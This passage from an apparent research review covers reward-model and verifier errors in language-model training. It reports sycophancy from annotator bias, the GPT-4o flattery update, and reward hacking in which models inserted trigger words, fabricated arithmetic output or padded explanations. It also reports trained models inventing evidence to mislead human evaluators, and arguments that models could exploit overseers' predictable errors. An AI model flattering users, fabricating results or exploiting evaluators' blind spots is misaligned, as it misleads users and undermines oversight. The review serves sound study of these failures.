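The policy must also produce the feature some of the time before training, because reweighting can only multiply existing probabilities. A multiplier of 7.4 raises a starting share of 30% to 76%, but it raises a share of 1% only to 7% and leaves a share of zero unchanged. Repeated training can make up for a low start. If developers trained the resulting policy for another round with the same reward gap, the share would rise from 7% to 36%.

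Finally, the gain from flattery must exceed any loss from lower quality. Suppose flattery makes an answer worse, so that annotators without a lean would choose it 40% of the time. A lean of 0.20 raises this to 45%. Training with β = 10 then reduces flattering answers from 30% to 5%. Without the lean, it would have reduced them to 0.7%, so the lean leaves about seven times as many flattering answers. A policy gains most from flattery on prompts where it lowers quality only slightly, such as requests for feedback on a poem.

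### Reward models and mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a mistaken user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

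They then applied best-of-N sampling to responses from a different model. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and less common on the other prompts, which were the majority. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of change, even for responses that weren't used to measure it.

The experiments started with finished reward models, so they do not show how much of the gap came from annotators. A reward model can also favour agreement because it generalises badly from unbiased labels.

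Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward for each agreeing response whenever that amount is positive. In the flattery example, the formula gives 0.20, which removes the gap exactly. To apply the correction, developers would need a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes instead. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

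### Agreement with the user in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, was an early attempt to measure the lean in the labels themselves. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of the company's helpful-and-harmless dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or less assertive. A statistical model then used these features to predict annotators' choices. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

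Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which response won, though not always the strongest. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. Single features changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, slightly larger than the gap in the flattery example. With β = 10 and nothing to offset it, even a gap this small would raise the share of responses with the feature from 30% to 83%.

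Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to whether users liked a text, and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated such mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

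Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people and the reward model favored persuasive falsehoods over corrections. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote responses that endorsed or corrected each one. The reward model scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time, though this may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, since the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

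Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts and could not look anything up, so they probably erred because they could not tell which response was right, not because they wanted a model to agree with them.

These results date from 2023 and concern models that Anthropic has since replaced. In a newer analysis from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and so deserved agreement. The model also rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The analysis covered three datasets: Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (HH-RLHF), votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries.

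The last column of the table covers invalid claims about moral or personal matters. It gives the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, leaving out ties | Difference on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
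| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% | −2.3 points |

Overall, people in all three datasets chose the more agreeable response more often, but this is not necessarily a directional bias, because the better response often agrees with the user when the user is right. For valid factual claims, the difference was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena.

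The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because its labels favoured agreement most clearly when the user's claim was invalid. Visitors to the site judge replies to their own messages, so the result fits the conjecture that people favour agreement with their own mistakes. But the datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators prefer flattery only for certain mixtures of claims, users and instructions. The conclusion is reasonable, but a policy can learn to agree on just those prompts. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. The learned reward could then be wrong even if the labels were correct.

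Language models that supply preference labels can introduce their own lean. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge model favour sycophancy. They trained a three-billion-parameter model using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was on average 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised a value than when they suppressed it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows that well-meant instructions can introduce a bias, but not that they usually do.

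### Length, confidence and wrong answers that persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses because they were long or assertive. In one study from 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the model learned to write longer answers of lower quality. People may approve of longer answers because they contain more useful information, but a gain in reward alongside a loss of quality is enough to establish a bias.

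Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model could also make people worse at spotting its errors. They trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialised one based on people's judgments of such arguments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing each program's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

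Evaluators then judged the responses without knowing whether each came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
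| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training made the models' answers barely more correct, if at all. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence when answering questions, and they wrote programs that were harder to read and avoided the common errors that people check for.

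Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the training behind these numbers, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable, and the reward models saw no passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning the right answer, and the reward models could judge only how convincing an argument sounded.

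Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They then kept the newer model and the reasoning, but again cut the passages short for the policy and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

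Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. It does illustrate what happens when a reward model can't recognise a correct answer. The model then can't penalise a wrong one, so lost quality doesn't cancel the reward gained from persuasion. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, so their work does not refute those findings.

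### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a released product involved ratings from users rather than comparisons by hired annotators. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

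OpenAI gave a fuller account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said user ratings can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

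Changing the weights of the signals can reverse what a policy learns even if the signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, while user ratings score it 0.5 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.14 points below the plain one overall, but at 60% it scores 0.02 points above.

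OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its general evaluations looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable results from users.

OpenAI's trial was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of judgment that may have caused the problem. If users' ratings favour agreeable responses during training, their reactions in a trial will probably favour them too. Testing more users would have reduced the random error but not this bias.

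OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the new reward while keeping the other changes. The case is therefore good evidence that an update can increase sycophancy while users appear satisfied, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Researchers can separate such causes more cleanly in experiments where they add known errors to a verifier.

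### Predictable errors in AI safety writing

Writers on AI safety had worried about predictable human errors well before that update. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes a hypothetical company that trains a very capable model on human feedback. When evaluators hold a false belief and the model knows better, an honest answer will predictably get less reward than one that repeats the belief. The model could also get more reward by causing harms that people systematically underestimate. Cotra doesn't explicitly contrast these errors with random ones, but the argument depends on the difference, because a model can't plan around mistakes it can't predict. Hiring more thoughtful evaluators would help with the earlier evaluators' mistakes, but the model would still have an incentive to exploit any biases the new ones had.

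*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, is about debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue opposing sides and people judge parts of the argument. Irving considers a procedure that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but unsafe with the errors they actually make.

A low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't solve this problem, because trained debaters may steer the argument towards the unusual questions that people get wrong. The same thing happens when training raises one kind of answer from 0.6% of a policy's answers to 52%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems that carry out safety research, and says optimization would concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

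## Training experiments with random and systematic reward errors

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, and nobody could measure exactly how good each answer was. Experiments with verifiers avoid both problems. In arithmetic and programming, researchers can check every response, so they can introduce one chosen type of error into a verifier, train a model on its rewards and track how many of the model's answers are actually correct. The model also learns from the verifier's rewards without a reward model in between.

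*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare random and systematic verifier errors. The random errors correspond to random disagreement between annotators. A systematic error depends on the question or the response, for example on whether the response contains a particular word, so a policy can learn to cause or avoid it.

### Arithmetic with a faulty verifier

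Egashira and colleagues trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps with a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times, here four. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

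Each run in the table used one kind of error. The percentages are the share of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

| Verifier's error during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
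| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Its accuracy rose more slowly than with a perfect verifier but ended near the same level. Random errors affected OLMo more. It finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Training stopped at 500 steps, so it is unclear whether OLMo would have caught up with more training.

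Accepting wrong answers for a systematic reason did far more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, the models learned to give such answers. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the four responses to a question usually earned the same reward and learning stalled. Accuracy also stalled when the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "Certainly". The Qwen model began its responses with the word, then reasoned much as before, mostly correctly. Its final accuracy of 64.3% overstates the improvement, because the untrained model already scored 53.3% with less random sampling.

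With "python", accuracy fell below its starting level. The model wrote Python-like code rather than just inserting the word, and followed it with a block of supposed output containing an arbitrary number. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. Every such response earned the full reward, so training led the model to make up results instead of calculating them.

The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much it would reduce the models' accuracy. In one variation, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It made fewer errors at the start than the one that accepted near misses on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. They suggest that it pushed the models consistently towards overestimating or underestimating.

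The broad pattern was the same across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Which triggers cause a collapse

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over responses y that contain trigger t,

where A*(y) is the advantage that response y would have under a perfect verifier. Suppose two of four responses are correct. The correct ones then have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. A word that appears in one correct and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of 0, and a word that appears only in the wrong ones has −1. The measure therefore shows whether responses containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than the model's other responses.

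They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time accepting any response that contained a chosen three-word phrase. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses. Four of these runs showed the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeat the prompt without answering |
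| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | Use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Answer correctly without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | Use the phrase in correct working |

Phrases that accompanied good answers spread even when they were less common, and accuracy stalled because the verifier soon accepted everything. Phrases that accompanied bad answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start but tended to die out if they were rarer.

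The model stopped using "let me verify" even though the phrase always earned the full reward, probably because its advantage shrank as the model improved. A guaranteed reward is a large advantage when other responses are correct 20% of the time, but a small one when they are correct 90% of the time. A common phrase can come to dominate the model's responses before its advantage shrinks.

A trigger has no effect if the model never produces it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word during training, and its accuracy rose as it would have with a perfect verifier.

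They also made the verifier accept wrong answers containing "python" only some of the time. At 80%, accuracy no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model's accuracy started to collapse but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. Conditional advantage can't explain the difference, because it depends on whether answers are truly correct and so doesn't change with how often the trigger is rewarded. The trigger's average reward explains it better. A trigger rewarded 80% of the time earns more than the model's arithmetic early in training, but less once the arithmetic is more than 80% accurate. A trigger rewarded 50% of the time should also have earned more at first, when only about 20% of answers were correct, but accuracy may have passed 50% before the models could learn to use it.

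### Rejecting correct answers in English

Systematic errors were much less harmful when the verifier rejected correct answers instead of accepting wrong ones. In the most extreme case, it rejected every response that language-detection software classified as English, which at first meant nearly every correct answer. The models still learned arithmetic, after a longer delay.

They could do so because wrong answers never earned a reward, and correct answers earned one only if the detector did not classify them as English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the detector. If a model has no such way to earn a reward, for example because the verifier rejects every answer on some topic, it gets no useful signal there.

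The accuracy figures don't measure whether the model answers in the user's language. The model avoided the verifier's error by learning to answer English questions in Chinese. Its arithmetic accuracy recovered, but a correct answer in Chinese is less useful to a person who asked in English.

### How much random error training can absorb

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when training should survive random errors. Their theory depends on one number:

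J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores correctness has a J of 0. J is also the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then in the simplest version of the theory GRPO changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

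where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything multiplying J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether errors become rarer or more common. As long as J is positive, the theory predicts that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They randomly flipped verdicts from a test-based verifier and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

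| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory, including the collapse when J is only slightly negative. The prediction about the endpoint is unresolved because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. The two runs with a J of 0.3 also show that wrong acceptances can do more harm than wrong rejections. The formula explains this at the start of training, when most programs are wrong. Accepting 70% of wrong programs makes the rewards vary more, and dividing by that larger σ makes the initial push towards correct programs less than half as strong.

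The theory also predicts a lasting loss when training includes a KL penalty, because the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J puts that point closer to the starting policy.

Some models tolerate more noise than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of math problems, compared with 75.85% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicted slower learning rather than a collapse.

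The Qwen result may also partly reflect what the model knew before training. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. In another study, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. A high score after noisy training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the noisy rewards, at least for these models on this test.

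In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, scoring each program by the share of its three tests that it passed. In their main experiment, they added noise by sometimes reversing every test result for a whole group of responses to a problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score on 90 other problems stayed within 1 percentage point of noise-free training, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

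Reversing a whole group is a mild error because it only flips the sign of every advantage. If a share f of groups is reversed, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as f is below one half. Reversing the results of individual responses scrambles the ranking within a group. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with individual responses reversed, compared with 0.900 without noise. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few runs.

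Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. That looks like overoptimization, although they did not identify what the policy was exploiting. Their paper's title therefore applies to the random errors they tested, and they make no claim about persistent biases.

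### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the apparent conflicts come from studying different errors. Plesner and colleagues, for instance, reversed rewards at random. A paper that called noisy data destructive used the model's own wrong answers as reference answers. Accuracy in that paper fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The training setup also matters. In one study that used a KL penalty and left out a common safeguard on the size of updates, random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

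Policies also fail to exploit some systematic errors in real verifiers. In one study, incomplete tests for Python problems accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on a stricter evaluation changed by only 0.20, and the model did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs. By contrast, a policy trained against a language-model judge learned to write a stock opening with no answer after it, which the judge approved. Eventually 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

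The review's conclusion is convincing as a general pattern, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest another reason for the disagreements. They trained a tiny language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted responses. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs.

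The effect arises because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem. Accepting the wrong answer on one problem raises its probability on all of them, and rejecting it lowers that probability. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, sharing the wrong answer no longer made a difference. The learning rate changed the results considerably, and a model this small can only suggest what happens in large ones. Still, the mechanism is a reason to worry more about an error that annotators make on every topic, such as favouring flattery, than about equally frequent mistakes over unrelated facts.

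Another experiment suggests that random errors are not always mild. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why access-control software had allowed or blocked a request. The features of the request that determined the decision can be calculated exactly, so the researchers could score every explanation. The average score was 0.731 before this stage of training, and two runs with correct rewards raised it to 0.838 and 0.905.

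One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. It did not penalize citing irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations, in one example citing eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. But a verifier that randomly misread 15% of features did about as much harm, with true scores of 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs.

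This doesn't directly contradict the other experiments. The noise was heavy: if each of ten features has a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misread feature. The researchers also added the noise to the features that the verifier read rather than to the final reward. The size of the resulting error can depend on how many features an explanation cites, so noise that is random in the features may not be random by the time it reaches the policy.

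Another verifier used an outdated version of the access rules and scored explanations far too low, but the model still improved to 0.875 and 0.840. The verifier marked down good and bad explanations by similar amounts, so it mostly ranked them correctly. An annotator who is equally strict with every response is harmless for the same reason.

Researchers could identify these outcomes only because they knew the true reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the record of a training run alone, however detailed, cannot reveal accepted errors, because the record of an accepted response is the same whether the response was correct or not. Rewards can therefore rise while the share of correct responses falls. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses at the start and 70% later, but the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%. Correct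 responses then fall from 54% of the total to 49%. Moya and colleagues show that finding and correcting such errors requires outside information, such as a separate check of some accepted responses.

In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect verifier every tenth step largely prevented accuracy from stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

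### Applying the results to preference labels

Of these results, the one for random errors applies most directly to preference labels. If annotators reverse a share f of preferences at random, the equivalent of J is 1 − 2f, which is also the factor by which the reversals shrink a win rate's distance from 50%. If all disagreement is random, agreement rates of 60% and 80% correspond to a J of about 0.45 and 0.77. Rad and colleagues' model improved throughout that range, and with a J as low as 0.3.

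The experiments also support the claim that an error's frequency is a poor guide to whether a policy can exploit it. To exploit an error, a policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and the trigger must receive a higher reward than a good answer. Chatbots already write long, confident and agreeable responses at the start of training, so annotators' most plausible biases would easily meet the first condition. Length and confidence may also accompany good answers, as "Certainly" did. That would make stalled progress more likely than a collapse, but nobody has tested this prediction on human labels.

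The mild effect of rejecting correct answers does not extend to preference comparisons. A verifier judges each response separately, so it can reject a correct answer without rewarding a wrong one. In a comparison, annotators who wrongly reject a short, correct answer also reward the worse answer beside it.

Human errors are seldom deterministic, but a policy can still exploit them, even though the trigger that was rewarded half the time went unexploited. A reward model learns from the average of many labels, so even a 55% preference for flattery gives every flattering answer a small, steady bonus instead of an occasional large one. The policy can exploit that bonus wherever it exceeds the reward lost through lower quality.

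A reward model's scores also have no fixed maximum, whereas the arithmetic models stopped learning once every response earned the full reward. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding responses within a particular range of lengths usually caused only a delay, because the models had trouble hitting the range. A reward model that favours length may keep giving higher scores to longer responses, and writing longer responses is easier than hitting a range.

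Annotators also make several kinds of error at once, and the effects can interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", giving priority to the rule against English. Qwen answered in Chinese and stopped using the word, so the errors caused only a delay, but OLMo collapsed. There is less evidence from preference labels themselves. Gupta and Joshi cite one study of reinforcement learning from preferences in which errors that depended on features of the behaviour sometimes badly degraded a method designed to resist noise.

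The largest difference between these experiments and training on preference labels is the reward model. In most of the experiments, researchers drew new random errors throughout training, so the errors could average out. Annotators' mistakes are in a fixed set of labels, and if a reward model happens to learn an error from them, it will repeat that error whenever the policy's outputs trigger it.

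## How random label noise can leave exploitable errors in a reward model

The strongest objection to calling random disagreement harmless is that a reward model's errors stay fixed while training pushes the policy towards high scores. Random errors favour no feature if there are enough labels, but in a finite dataset they can favour some features by chance.

Suppose responses can have any of 1,000 features unrelated to quality, such as particular opening words. For each feature, the dataset contains 400 comparisons between two equally good responses, only one of which has it. Annotators choose at random, so each feature should win about 200 times. By luck, about 25 of the features will win at least 220 times, or 55%. The labels don't distinguish these features from flattery that annotators really do choose 55% of the time, and a policy can get the same extra reward from the reward model by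 using them. With 1,600 comparisons per feature, probably none of the 1,000 would reach 55%.

### One unlucky comparison

Random label noise does the most damage where comparisons are rare. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that option 3 wins that single comparison. If it does, the best fit scores option 3 infinitely far above option 1, because option 3 won their only comparison. A policy trained on these scores without a KL penalty always picks option 3 and earns a true reward of 0.

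This error disappears with unlimited labels if each pair keeps its share of the comparisons. But for any dataset of more than 500 labels, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which one crucial pair appears only about once, so the policy picks a worthless option at least 9% of the time. A neural reward model wouldn't depend so heavily on a single label, because it also learns from similar responses, but it can still have very few labels for an unusual kind of response.

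How closely developers fit the labels also matters. If all options start with equal scores, one small training update ranks them by wins minus losses. Option 1 has about 460 more wins than losses against option 2, while option 3 has a single win, so option 1 stays on top. Zhu and colleagues see this as one reason stopping after one or two passes through the data works well. Their own method gradually blends each label with the reward model's prediction, which keeps rarely compared options near their starting scores.

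Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on language models, using labels drawn at random from a larger reward model's scores. Ordinary training led to overoptimization within a few thousand steps, while quality kept rising with the new method. They attribute overoptimization to variance in the labels but accept that bias may contribute.

### How selection finds errors

A reward model's score for a response is the response's quality plus an error. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead, because optimization concentrates on responses where the error is large.

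A small example with best-of-N sampling shows this. Suppose 99% of a model's responses are ordinary. Their quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them exactly right. The other 1% contain a phrase that won too many comparisons by luck. Their quality is 0, but the reward model scores each one 5. On average, the reward model overrates responses by only 0.05 points, and it ranks about 99% of random pairs correctly.

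| Responses to choose from | Chance that at least one has the phrase | Average score of the chosen response | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Choosing the highest-scoring response from up to 16 mostly yields better answers. Choosing from 256 nearly always selects a response containing the phrase, and most of the improvement is lost even though the score is higher than ever. Testing this reward model on random pairs would give a developer little warning of the problem.

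### AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators

Dubois and colleagues saw this pattern in 2023 in experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained reward models on labels from three sources: crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices were reversed 25% of the time, and a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave the same answer to the same question. They then optimized against each reward model and measured how often the resulting responses beat those of an older OpenAI model.

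With the human labels and the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased, but it didn't fall with the consistent GPT-4 annotator. In each case, though, the source of the training labels also judged the results, with the reversals removed for the noisy pool. So if GPT-4 had a bias, responses that exploited it would have counted as better.

Comparisons judged by people avoid that problem. The policy trained on the noisy pool won 43% of its comparisons, about the same as the 44% the model won before this training. The policy trained on the consistent annotator won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. Each figure has a standard error of a little under 2 points, so the gap between 43% and 50% is unlikely to be due to chance.

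That gap can't be attributed to random noise alone. The noisy pool used three language models, two of them weaker than GPT-4, with prompts that differed in format and examples. Dubois and colleagues told one simulated annotator to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones, and they let the pool's answers vary between runs. The consistent annotator used one model and one prompt, without that variation between runs.

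Another experiment from the same project separates these causes better. Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-4's labels and on the pool's, with and without random reversals, and used them for best-of-N sampling. The win rate kept rising for both kinds of label when there were no reversals. With reversals, overoptimization appeared even for the single GPT-4 annotator, though it was strongest for the pool. This is good evidence that random noise can cause overoptimization by itself.

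The same researchers describe their added noise as unbiased, and they left it out of the evaluations because uniform noise doesn't change how models rank. Both statements are right about the average of many labels, but a reward model trained on about 10,000 labels also learns from the particular reversals in that dataset. If the usual formula holds, these 10,000 labels, with 25% reversed, were about as informative as 2,500 with none reversed.

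The amount of noise matters too. Dubois and colleagues tried reversal rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest that caused overoptimization. If reversals were the only source of disagreement, two annotators would agree 71% of the time at a reversal rate of 17.5% and 62.5% of the time at 25%. Overoptimization therefore first appeared at an agreement rate near the bottom of the published range for human annotators, at least with this dataset size and the number of samples they tried.

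Dubois and colleagues suspect that the overoptimization with human labels was partly due to variability between and within annotators. But the crowdworkers also chose the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time, so the reward model may have learned a directional bias that contributed to the overoptimization.

### Five reward models trained on the same noisy labels

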